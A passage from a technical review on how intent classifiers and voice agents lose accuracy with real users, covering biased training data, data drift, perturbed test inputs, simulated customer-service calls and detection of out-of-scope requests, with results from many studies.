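Classifiers trained on narrow samples around one typical sentence scored 10 points lower on TOP and 17 points lower on SNIPS than classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Starting from several sentences per intent usually worked better than starting from one, which supports asking several people to write examples of each intent. When the researchers kept 10% of SNIPS instead of 1%, the loss from a narrow sample shrank to about 4 points.

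ATIS gave the opposite result because many of its intents are rare. A random 1% sample contained only one or two sentences for some of them, while the biased samples contained slightly more. When a training sample is very small, a few extra sentences for the rare intents can help more than keeping the right proportions.

The 34.4% on SNIPS came from samples in which both the wording and the intent mix were badly distorted. One sample had 79 sentences about booking restaurants, two about the weather and one about playing music. Using machine labels from a teacher lowered accuracy slightly, to 33.9%, probably because a teacher trained on one music request will mislabel most others. On the other samples, such labels usually added less than 4 points. The teacher that Gaspers and colleagues trained on skewed ATIS data was much more useful, probably because it had about ten times as many labelled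 sentences.

Li and colleagues also grouped similar sentences into clusters. Where at least 80% of the labelled sentences in a cluster had the same intent, they gave that label to the rest. This raised accuracy on SNIPS from 34.4% to 73.5%, but lowered it by 8 to 26 points on the ATIS and TOP samples that were narrow within each intent. The method may suit SNIPS because it has only seven intents, whereas the rare intents in ATIS are unlikely to get their own clusters. Artificial sentences, including some from a language model, usually helped more than either kind of machine labelling.

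### Imitating the users' style

If users write more tersely than the people in the training data, an obvious remedy is to make the training data terser. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Zhang and Yu at Amazon, tested this on typed customer service messages. The training data were 13,000 opening messages from customers to human agents, and the test data were 1,357 messages from customers to a chatbot. Both sets came from real customers, so the comparison excludes the artificial habits of crowd workers. It also excludes the effects of speech, because the messages were typed.

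A language model rated the messages on a five-point scale. Customers were less polite to the chatbot, and their grammar was slightly worse, but they gave as much information and were just as clear. Zhang and Yu then had the language model rewrite the training messages in two ways. The terse rewrites were meant to score one point lower on grammar, politeness and variety of words, and the formal rewrites one point higher. A polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse version.

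The table compares each set with the original messages to human agents. The last column gives the relative change in intent accuracy on the chatbot messages after training on that set.

| Messages | Grammar | Politeness | Variety of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot (test data) | −5% | −13% | −1% | – |
| Terse rewrites | −16% | −19% | −13% | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites | +57% | +68% | +48% | −1.8% |
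| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | +35% | +45% | +31% | +2.9% |

The terse rewrites differed from the original messages far more than real customers' messages did. The drop in grammar score was three times as large, and the drop in word variety was about nine times as large. On both measures, the original messages were closer to the test data than the rewrites were.

Rewriting messages with a language model may also drop or blur words that distinguish similar intents, such as cancelling an order and returning it. When Zhang and Yu left the training data alone and rewrote the less polished chatbot messages at test time to resemble messages to human agents, accuracy fell by 1.9%. Terse and formal rewriting of the training data also reduced accuracy by about 2%, although the three kinds of rewriting changed the style in different directions.

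The combined set may have done better mainly because it kept the undamaged originals. It was also larger, and the experiment had no single-style set of the same size. Zhang and Yu's explanation, that variety makes the classifier more robust, is therefore plausible but not established. The effects are also small. If the original accuracy was 80% (the paper gives only relative changes), the classifier got about 31 more of the 1,357 messages right when trained on the combined set and about 28 fewer when trained on the terse set.

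### What crowd workers see before they write

Developers who have no users yet can still choose how to collect training sentences. Kang and colleagues compared the scenario and paraphrasing jobs for their banking assistant by training classifiers on about 4,700 sentences from each. They tested the classifiers on 3,988 sentences, a mixture of customers' queries and developers' examples.

They also wanted to know what makes a training set good, so they defined a distance between two sentences $a$ and $b$:

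$$D(a,b) = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{n=1}^{3} \frac{|a_n \cap b_n|}{|a_n \cup b_n|}$$

Here $a_n$ is the set of all sequences of $n$ consecutive words in sentence $a$. "What is my balance" and "show my balance" share two of their five distinct words, one of four word pairs and no triples, so their distance is 0.78. Diversity is the average distance between training sentences with the same intent. Coverage measures how closely the training set matches the test set. It is the average, over all test sentences, of one minus the distance to the nearest training sentence with the same intent.

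| What workers saw | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general scenario per intent | 69.7% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| One general and three specific scenarios | 75.5% | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| One general sentence to paraphrase | 70.5% | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| One general and three specific sentences | 76.4% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Four sentences from the test set to paraphrase | 84.7% | 0.40 | 0.92 |

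These accuracies are for FastText, a small neural classifier. Scenarios and paraphrasing worked about equally well, even though a scenario leaves workers freer to choose their words. Using both general and specific prompts added about 6 points.

Changing the source of the prompts produced the largest gain. Kang and colleagues split the test set in half, gave workers sentences from the first half to paraphrase, and tested the classifier on the second half. Accuracy was 8 points higher than with four prompts written by engineers. With the total number of training sentences held constant, accuracy rose from 71.7% with one test-set sentence per intent to 79.3% with two and 86.0% with five. The result with one test-set sentence was hardly better than with one general sentence from an engineer. The engineers' four prompts were probably variations on one idea, whereas customers had come up with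 their sentences independently.

Part of the gain may come from overlap between the halves. If many customers ask the same question in nearly the same words, one version can become a prompt while another is in the test. The method also requires some existing users, but it needs only a few queries per intent, far less data than the recordings of other children that improved the home version of Kid Space.

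Diversity was a poor guide to accuracy. As the training set grew from a few hundred sentences to 5,000, accuracy and coverage both rose, while diversity stayed above 0.90. Crowd workers can keep writing sentences that differ from one another without getting much closer to what customers say. A developer can calculate diversity before launch, but unfortunately needs real queries to calculate coverage.

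Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection*, trained a simple classifier after each round of paraphrasing and put the words it relied on most for each intent on a taboo list. Workers who could not write "routing" or "number" asked for their bank's "nine aba digits" or the first set of numbers on the bottom of a cheque.

The researchers collected about 6,000 banking sentences in this way and compared them with two other collections of similar size. One came from ordinary paraphrasing with fixed prompts. The other used a method from *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems*, which finds the most unusual sentences in each round and uses them as prompts for the next. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier.

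| Training sentences | Tested on ordinary paraphrases | Tested on paraphrases of unusual sentences | Tested on sentences with banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrases | 99.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Paraphrases of unusual sentences | 98.7% | 98.4% | 80.9% |
| Sentences with banned words | 99.0% | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| A mixture of all three | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Each method worked best on its own kind of test sentence. Training on paraphrases written with certain words banned also raised accuracy on paraphrases of unusual sentences, from 83.2% to 89.7%. But training on paraphrases of unusual sentences gave slightly lower accuracy on the banned-word test sentences than training on ordinary paraphrases did. Adding one kind of variety to the training data therefore does not make a classifier robust to every other kind. Accuracy on ordinary paraphrases hardly fell with either method,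 probably because all three collections shared a first round without restrictions.

Larson and colleagues also used banned words to make existing test sets harder. One came from the 150-intent dataset in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification*, whose training sentences were collected with the same kinds of crowdsourcing job that Kang and colleagues used. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when workers had to avoid two words per intent, and to 74.5% when they had to avoid six. FastText's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 29.0% with six banned words. BERT's pretraining evidently helped it with synonyms, so the benefit of better prompts that Kang and colleagues measured with FastText might be smaller with a modern classifier.

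Crowd workers wrote all of these test sentences, and real users are not banned from using particular words. Some users will say "uncle sam" when they mean taxes, but few will call their car's tyres "shoes", as one worker did.

### Training data that goes stale

Even training data from real users becomes less representative over time. New songs and films come out, Christmas requests come and go, and the assistant gains new functions. In *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models* (2021), Do, Gaspers and colleagues measured this effect in a German voice assistant. They divided its data into 52 consecutive three-week periods. For each period, they trained a model and tested it on data from that period and the next.

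| Domain | Largest rise in semantic error rate | Largest fall | Periods with a rise of more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.8 points | 2.9 points | 12% |
| Smart home | 3.3 points | 4.0 points | 15% |
| Shopping | 4.1 points | 6.1 points | 29% |
| Video | 10.0 points | 7.5 points | 38% |

The error rate often fell, even though the model was three weeks older. The two tests used different utterances, so a period with unusually easy requests could hide the effect of age. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by testing an older and a newer music model on the same data. The older model had missed one three-week update. Its error rate was at most half a point higher in 36 of 60 comparisons, at most one point higher in 46, and at most two points higher in 56. For music, then, the losses from a few weeks of ageing were small compared with those from laboratory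 data. Neither experiment followed a model for a year without retraining. The figures also combine errors in intents with errors in details such as song titles, and those details probably go out of date faster than intents.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained language models on typed chatbot prompts from different parts of a 13-month collection. Models trained only on older prompts lost 44% of comparisons with models whose training data ran up to the test period, and won 37%. The disadvantage tended to grow with the delay between the training and test prompts. Differences between groups of users had a far larger effect. Models trained on one group and tested on another lost 88% of comparisons and won 2%. Another language model judged which written answer was better, so these figures cannot be converted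 into intent accuracy.

Retraining on a fixed schedule prevents most of the damage but is expensive. Do and colleagues therefore tried to predict, without new labels, when a model would get worse. Their first predictor was a linear regression that used the distance between old and new utterances, changes in the model's confidence, and how easily a classifier could distinguish the old data from the new. For music, following its predictions would have meant skipping 45 of 60 updates, and 82% of the skipped updates would have improved the error rate by no more than one point. Skipping updates at random would have met the same standard 77% of the time, so the predictor added little.

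A later version, described in *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates* (2022), did better. Do and colleagues studied 234 past model releases and found that the error rate had risen in 126 of them. Their new detector chose which models not to retrain and was right 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 45% to 47% for random choices. They then ran two versions of the live assistant for ten days, one with every model retrained and one with only about half retrained, as the detector advised. Errors did not increase significantly with selective retraining, and the cost of graphics processors for training fell by 46.4%.

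The researchers did not include a third version without any retraining, because they did not want to risk giving customers worse service. Leaving all the models alone might have worked just as well for those ten days. Developers still lack a well-tested rule for when to retrain. *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026) recommends setting a trigger in advance, based on drift or on freshly labelled utterances, but leaves testing one to future work.

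## Experiments that change the wording or the sound of the test input

Researchers can keep a trained classifier fixed and change only the sentences they test it on. In one test, adding a phrase like "if you can" to the end of every request lowered intent accuracy by less than 3 points, but halved the share of requests for which the classifier got both the intent and every detail right. Tests that alter the sound usually measure something broader than intent accuracy, such as task completion. When researchers added noise, varied accents and interruptions to simulated customer service calls, the share of tasks that three voice agents completed fell by 5 to 14 percentage points.

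### Fillers, synonyms and slips of the tongue

*NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) presents ten operators, small programs that each make one change to a test sentence. Four insert a filler such as "like", "actually" or "if you can" at different places. Five replace a word with a synonym suggested by the language model BERT. The last replaces a word with one that sounds similar, as a slip of the tongue or a recognition error might. For example, the operators change the SNIPS request "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" to "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist if you can", "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist" and "add tua to sxsw fresh playlist".

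The researchers trained two classifiers on the unaltered training sentences of ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED (a crowdsourced collection with 69 intents), then altered every test sentence. The table gives the results for the better classifier, which used BERT. A request counts as correct in end-to-end accuracy only if the classifier gets the intent and all the details right.

| Change to every test sentence | Intent, ATIS | Intent, SNIPS | Intent, NLU-ED | Intent, mean | End-to-end, mean |
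|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 98.3% | 85.1% | 93.3% | 80.6% |
| Filler after the verb | 96.5% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Filler before the verb | 96.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% | 92.8% | 76.9% |
| Filler at the beginning | 96.2% | 97.1% | 80.8% | 91.4% | 68.2% |
| Filler at the end | 96.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% | 90.7% | 40.3% |
| Synonym for a function word | 94.8% | 96.7% | 78.9% | 90.1% | 70.3% |
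| Synonym for a verb | 95.3% | 95.1% | 74.2% | 88.2% | 62.3% |
| Similar-sounding word | 92.7% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 87.2% | 58.5% |
| Synonym for an adjective | 92.7% | 95.4% | 69.7% | 85.9% | 44.7% |
| Synonym for a random content word | 90.5% | 94.4% | 71.0% | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| Synonym for an adverb | 89.1% | 94.3% | 65.6% | 83.0% | 43.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in accuracy of up to 40%, is for end-to-end accuracy when a filler is added to the end of the request. On SNIPS this measure dropped from 87.9% to 13.1%, while intent accuracy dropped by only 0.6 points. SNIPS requests often end with a name, and the model probably treated the filler as part of it, for example by taking "sxsw fresh playlist if you can" as the name of a playlist. Such an error would annoy a user as much as a wrong intent, but the figure is weak evidence about intent classification.

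Synonyms lowered intent accuracy more, though some of those errors are not really the classifier's fault. "Play tune to sxsw fresh playlist" is still labelled as adding a song to a playlist, but a person might well label it as playing music. BERT suggests replacements that fit the gap but don't always mean the same as the original word. If a sentence has no adverb, the adverb operator usually replaces a noun instead, which is how "add tune" became "add prior".

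Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues asked 14 language researchers to check 120 altered sentences. These reviewers judged the intent label unreasonable in 11% of cases in one group and 14% in the other, compared with about 2.5% for a few unaltered sentences. When Alfonso-Hermelo's team altered each test sentence with a randomly chosen operator, mean intent accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Labels that no longer fit the altered sentences could account for the entire drop. However, the unaltered sentences were hand-picked for quality, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the operators damaged the labels.

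### Seven kinds of noise from a live service

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested seven kinds of variation that are common in the traffic of a commercial dialogue service. The altered sentences themselves did not come from real users. Trained staff rewrote between 98 and 243 ATIS or SNIPS sentences for each of five kinds, and a program added the other two, capitals and misspellings, to the full test sets. The table gives the intent accuracy of a BERT classifier. For the last column, the researchers also trained the classifier on machine-altered copies of the training sentences, covering all seven kinds of variation.

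| Kind of noise | Example, from "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" | ATIS | SNIPS | ATIS, trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | – | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Synonyms | "reserve a flight" | 76.8% | 98.5% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrases | "can you book me a flight" | 77.8% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Word forms | "start booking a flight" | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Abbreviations | "San Jose 2 NYC" | 85.5% | 97.6% | 89.2% |
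| Capitals | "BOOK A FLIGHT" | 72.2% | 23.3% | 98.3% |
| Misspellings | "book a flite" | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Punctuation | A full stop at the end | 98.9% | – | 99.2% |

Synonyms and paraphrases each lowered accuracy on ATIS by nearly 20 points compared with the original sentences, and abbreviations lowered it by 12. The classifier had learned to rely on single words. It linked "flight" with requests for flights and "plane" with questions about types of aircraft, so replacing "flights" with "planes" changed the label it predicted. This shortcut was probably easier to learn because ATIS has only 430 different words, excluding details such as city names, compared with 842 in SNIPS.

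Training on one kind of noise often improved accuracy on others. On ATIS, adding machine-made synonyms to the training data raised accuracy on paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%. Adding paraphrases raised accuracy on synonyms to 91.8%, slightly more than adding synonyms did. Training on one may help with the other partly because synonyms and paraphrases both weaken the link between an intent and a single word. Larson and colleagues found less transfer between the different kinds of unusual sentences they collected from crowd workers.

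Capitals were the exception because BERT splits an unfamiliar capitalised word into fragments, such as "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and training on other kinds of noise exposed the classifier to few such fragments. Capitalising half of the words in the added training sentences raised accuracy on capitals to at least 98% on both datasets.

### What speakers cannot do

People clearly use synonyms, paraphrases and different word forms when they speak. They also say some abbreviations, such as "NYC", but capital letters, misspellings and the difference between "2" and "to" can't be heard. For SNIPS, leaving out the typing errors removes almost all of the loss. Accuracy with synonyms, paraphrases and different word forms was between 98.0% and 98.5%, compared with 98.3% on the originals. The average loss of 13.5% that Sengupta and colleagues report across both datasets is therefore a poor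 guide for someone building a telephone system.

Capitals and punctuation can still matter in a spoken system, because some speech recognisers include them in their transcripts and others don't. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues also ran a test that added a final punctuation mark to each sentence that lacked one and removed it from each sentence that had one. The BERT-based classifier's intent accuracy on NLU-ED fell from 85.1% to 26.3%, a far bigger drop than any of the ten operators caused. Switching to a recogniser that ends each sentence with a full stop could cause a similar failure, even if users kept saying the same things. A few lines of code can fix this by putting the training sentences and the live transcripts into the same format.

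### Spoken conversations and newer models

Real speech differs from written text in many ways at once. In *How Robust r u?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded 107 conversations in which one person asked another for tourist information about San Francisco, and used them to test models that other researchers had trained on written conversations. Their speech recogniser had a word error rate of 24%, and in one transcript turned "price range" into "pressure engine".

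One model tracked what the user wanted, such as the area and price of a hotel. Its F1 score for these details was 90.8 on written conversations, 48.6 on human transcripts of spoken ones, and about 43 on the speech recogniser's transcripts of the same conversations. The first drop is much larger, but it reflects both the change from writing to speech and a change of city, from Cambridge to San Francisco. The second drop comes only from the recogniser's errors.

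Another task, closer to intent classification, required the model to notice when a user asked something that the database could not answer, such as what a hotel charges for parking. Two models' F1 scores fell from 94.6 and 96.8 on a mostly written test set to 77.2 and 76.0 on the recogniser's transcripts. There, they rarely raised false alarms but missed more than a third of the questions. Kim and colleagues improved detection by running a model on the recogniser's ten most likely transcripts and accepting a positive result for any of them. Okur and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for the children's learning game, where the recogniser often transcribed "five" as "bye".

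These 2021 experiments used BERT and other models that are small by current standards. Newer models handle hesitant speech better, though not perfectly. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) used disfluent speech, which contains repetitions, hesitations and self-corrections, to test language models that take speech directly as input. The models scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.97 for people, and their averages for different kinds of disfluency ranged from 0.48 to 0.97. A pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the speech and GPT-4o processed the transcript did better, and changes to the utterances hardly affected it.

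*Mind the Pause* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for pipelines. It found that current language models answer questions and translate less well from disfluent transcripts in several languages. The two results may be compatible, because Whisper tends to leave fillers out of its transcripts, so the language model receives a cleaner sentence. Neither test measured intent accuracy. Choosing an intent label is probably easier than translating, since one clear word can be enough.

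Background noise may also affect intents and details differently. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares a pipeline with a model that takes speech directly, using recordings in which the speech is about three times as powerful as the noise. When the recogniser garbled an important word, the pipeline usually got the request wrong, while the direct model could often still identify the type of request. In one example, though, the direct model identified the request correctly but wrote "rock" instead of "rap". When the transcript was correct, the pipeline was better at getting such details right. These are selected examples, so they don't measure how often each design fails.

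### Simulated telephone calls

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests complete voice agents on 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model plays the caller and a speech synthesiser reads its words aloud. The agents take in and produce speech directly, so they have no separate intent classifier. An agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the caller the required information.

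In the clean condition, callers have American accents, never interrupt and speak without background noise, although the sound still goes through telephone compression. The realistic condition adds several things:

- varied accents
- street or indoor noise, a sudden sound such as a barking dog about once a minute, muffled speech, and gaps where about 2% of the audio is lost
- interruptions, coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm", and remarks to somebody else, such as "hold on"

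For the shop's 114 tasks, the researchers also added the accents, the noise and the changes in turn-taking separately.

| Tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| All tasks, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Shop, clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Shop, noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Shop, accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Shop, turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
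| Shop, realistic | 30% | 45% | 39% |

GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the same tasks, so most of the gap between text and voice existed even without noise or unfamiliar accents. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in reasoning rather than hearing, since GPT-5 could reason at length before replying. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length first, completed 54%, only slightly more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

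The errors also seem to have causes other than mishearing. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that agents had completed under easier conditions. In 26 of them, the first serious error was that the agent misheard the caller, often when the caller spelled out a name or email address. In 29 it was faulty reasoning by the agent, and in 14 it was a mistake by the simulated caller.

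A small loss of understanding can also cause a large drop in completion rates. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 93% of the time, it completes 48% of tasks. At 90% it completes 35%, so a 3-point drop per step would be enough to explain a fall like OpenAI's. Real tasks vary in length and callers can correct some mistakes, so this example doesn't give the actual accuracy per step.

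Voice agents have improved quickly since then. *𝜏-voice*, a post by Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest jump came from an xAI model that reasons before it acts, which fits the view that reasoning was much of the problem. Riley (2026) reports in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 reached 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 71.6%.

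That lead is hard to interpret because the conditions may have differed. According to *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the GPT-Live models get extra instructions and a simulated caller with different settings. The leaderboard also uses a second version of the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

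Newer agents still often fail on harder calls. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on simulated calls about banking, insurance, travel and other subjects. The best one, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of its tasks; it had scored 67% on Sierra's test. Across all five agents, about one in six spoken credentials, such as account numbers, came through wrong. OpenAI's larger model completed 20% of the banking tasks and 67% of the travel tasks under the same kinds of noise and test settings.

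### The researcher chooses the dose

Altering the test input can isolate a cause, which a comparison of recruited and real callers cannot do. But the size of the drop depends on how often and how strongly the researcher disturbs the input. If the disturbances act independently, the loss in use is roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of real utterances that contain disturbance $k$, and $d_k$ is the drop in accuracy on utterances that contain it. Experiments like those of Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues estimate $d_k$ by disturbing every sentence, which sets $f_k$ to 100%.

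Fillers would probably lower accuracy much less in real use than in these experiments. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues mention that fillers make up about 1.6% of the words in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between people. SNIPS test sentences average nine words, and if fillers occurred independently at the Switchboard rate, about 14% of sentences that long would contain one. The four filler operators lowered mean intent accuracy by 1.4 points on average, so the expected loss would be about 0.2 points. People may hesitate more or less with a machine than with each other, but even at three times the Switchboard rate, the loss would be hard to notice.

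Hardly any user repeats a training sentence exactly, so how much the wording changes matters more than how often it changes. On ATIS, replacing one word with a synonym lowered intent accuracy by 1 to 7 points in Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues' experiment, but synonyms lowered it by nearly 20 points in Sengupta and colleagues' experiment. Both tested classifiers built on BERT. The drops may differ because the staff who rewrote sentences by hand for Sengupta and colleagues replaced informative words such as "flight" more often than Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues' program did. Neither experiment measured how far real travellers' wording differs from the training sentences.

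Researchers can also choose the alterations that do the most harm. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues built a hard test set by keeping, for each sentence, the altered version that made another BERT classifier least confident in the right answer. Mean intent accuracy fell to 82.9% and end-to-end accuracy to 28.9%. These results are useful as a rough worst case, but users do not choose their words to make a classifier fail.

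Adding up separately measured effects can also be misleading. In the shop tasks, noise, accents and turn-taking individually changed xAI's completion rate by −2, −18 and +4 points, a total of −16, but together they lowered it by only about 10. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. With 114 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the 4-point gain from turn-taking may not be real.

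Using word error rate to decide how many errors to add to the test input doesn't help much either. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two recognisers on 300 recordings of people reading out or mentioning values such as phone numbers and file paths. Both had a word error rate near 10%, but one preserved 87% of these values and the other 79%. Adding random errors to 10% of the words might not reproduce either result.

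Artificial disturbance can also understate the loss. It does not change the mix of intents or add requests that the designers didn't plan for. Adding fillers makes sentences longer, whereas children at home used only 2.3 words per utterance and Alexa users 2.9. The simulated callers in *τ-Voice* are more patient than real ones and never forget what they wanted. Their accents are synthetic, so Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative only. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids synthetic accents by using only recordings of real people, annotated for five kinds of disfluency.

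These tests are most useful for finding a weakness that developers can fix, such as xAI's trouble with accents or a classifier that fails on capital letters. OpenAI's *voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends testing one source of difficulty at a time, first with synthetic audio and then with recordings. To predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose with real users, developers would also have to measure how often each difficulty occurs in their own calls.

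A test score can be close to a field figure by coincidence. Riley reports SpaceXSI's statement that Grok Voice resolves roughly 70% of about 20,000 daily calls to the satellite internet company Starlink without human help. Grok Voice 3.0 scored almost the same on simulated calls, at 71.6%. But the callers and tasks are different, and an agent that completes a call without human help may still have made mistakes.

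## Requests the designers did not plan for

The altered sentences in those tests still asked for something on the intent list, but real users also ask for things that are not on it. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that people sent to three live chatbots. The shares that fitted none of the intents were 42%, 54% and 72%. A classifier can do very well on planned requests and still fail to detect many unplanned ones, so which of two classifiers is better can depend on the share of unplanned requests.

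### Ways to decline

A classifier that always picks the most probable intent from a fixed list will assign one even to a request the designers did not plan for. It can decline such requests only if developers add a mechanism such as a confidence threshold or an "out-of-scope" label. Raising the threshold makes the classifier decline more unplanned requests, but also more of the requests the designers planned for. An out-of-scope label requires out-of-scope sentences for training, whereas a threshold requires them only for choosing a sensible value. Developers can also train two classifiers, one to decide whether an utterance is in scope and one to pick an intent for the utterances that pass.

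How well an extra label works depends on its examples. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, tested these methods for IBM's chatbot platform. In most of their datasets, they removed some intents from the list and used their sentences as out-of-scope examples. A classifier with an extra label then caught, on average, 92.8% of test requests of the same kind, but only 32.7% of requests about unrelated subjects. The two averages cover different groups of datasets, which may account for part of the gap.

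Their own method measures how far an utterance is from the nearest training sentence, lowers the classifier's confidence accordingly, and then applies a threshold. It caught 80.8% of the first kind and 71.4% of the second. Qian and colleagues also mention that only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to tune the threshold, while the rest keep the default of 0.2.

### Why confidence can be high on an unfamiliar request

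During the COVID-19 lockdown, someone asked a mattress shop's chatbot "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" The chatbot had no intent for this question. All four commercial platforms that Arora and colleagues tested chose the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a given postcode, whose training sentences included "Do you deliver to my pincode".

A single familiar word can produce a confident answer because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the intents' scores. The mattress chatbot had 21 intents. Suppose "deliver" gives one of them a score of 5 and the other 20 a score of 0. The probability of the first is then

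$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 20\,e^0} = \frac{148}{168} \approx 88\%$$

The formula has no term that lowers this figure when the rest of the sentence is unfamiliar. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (2019) describes the same problem with requests that begin "Turn on ...". It adds a term to the training objective to favour evenly spread probabilities on out-of-scope examples, but developers again have to find suitable examples.

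In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of neural network can be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. These networks divide their input space into regions and are linear within each. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where further multiplication keeps increasing the differences between the class scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and scores of 6 and 0 give 99.8%. Confidence approaches 100% however little the input resembles the training data, so with a large enough multiplier the input will pass any rejection threshold below 100%.

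The theorem applies to inputs that can be scaled up without limit, which spoken sentences cannot. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly cover even images, because pixel values have a maximum. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also warns that two-dimensional pictures of overconfidence are a poor guide to complex tasks. Shared words are probably the more important cause in dialogue systems.

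*Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) found in a banking test that unsupported requests were harder to decline when they were close to the system's subject. Unsupported banking requests received confidence scores that were close to those of supported ones or overlapped with them, while requests about other subjects scored lower. A bank's customers mostly ask about banking, so a test set full of questions about sport and cooking will make the classifier look better at declining unsupported requests than it is.

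### CLINC150

The best-known test of whether a classifier recognizes requests outside its intents is CLINC150, the 150-intent dataset from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Its test set has 4,500 in-scope sentences and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. Crowd workers wrote some of the out-of-scope sentences by mistake, while trying to write for one of the 150 intents. They wrote the rest in response to prompts about topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the sentences meant to be out-of-scope actually were, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

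These are some of the results from 2019:

| Classifier | Way to decline | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Extra label, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT | Extra label, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT | Two classifiers, with added Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |
| Rasa | Extra label, 250 training examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

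Rasa, an open-source platform, had the highest out-of-scope recall, 66%, but its in-scope accuracy was 6 points below BERT's 96%.

The out-of-scope label had 100 training examples, which made up less than 1% of the training sentences, while 18% of the test sentences were out of scope. A rare label with no typical wording is hard to learn. Adding 150 examples raised BERT's recall on out-of-scope sentences by 19 points and hardly affected its in-scope accuracy.

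Even the 96% figure is generous. In *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020) picked the five test sentences for each intent that were least similar to the training sentences. BERT's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.6% on these sentences. The same kind of crowd workers wrote both sets, so real users' wording may well be harder still.

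### First messages to three live chatbots

The HINT3 test sets contain the first messages that chatbots received from real users over 15 days. Experts at the chatbot company Haptik wrote the training sentences, trying to imitate users after studying earlier queries. They wrote no out-of-scope sentences, because the range of possible ones is endless.

| | Mattress shop | Fitness supplement shop | Online gaming site |
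|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | 21 | 28 | 59 |
| Training sentences | 328 | 600 | 471 |
| Test messages | 397 | 991 | 983 |
| Out-of-scope share | 42% | 54% | 72% |
| Best in-scope accuracy | 73.5% | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| Agreement between annotators | 75.8% | 80.0% | 73.4% |

Arora and colleagues tested BERT and four commercial platforms, including Haptik's own. The in-scope accuracies in the table come from a threshold of only 0.1, which accepts nearly every request. These accuracies show roughly how well the best system could do on planned requests if unplanned ones did not matter.

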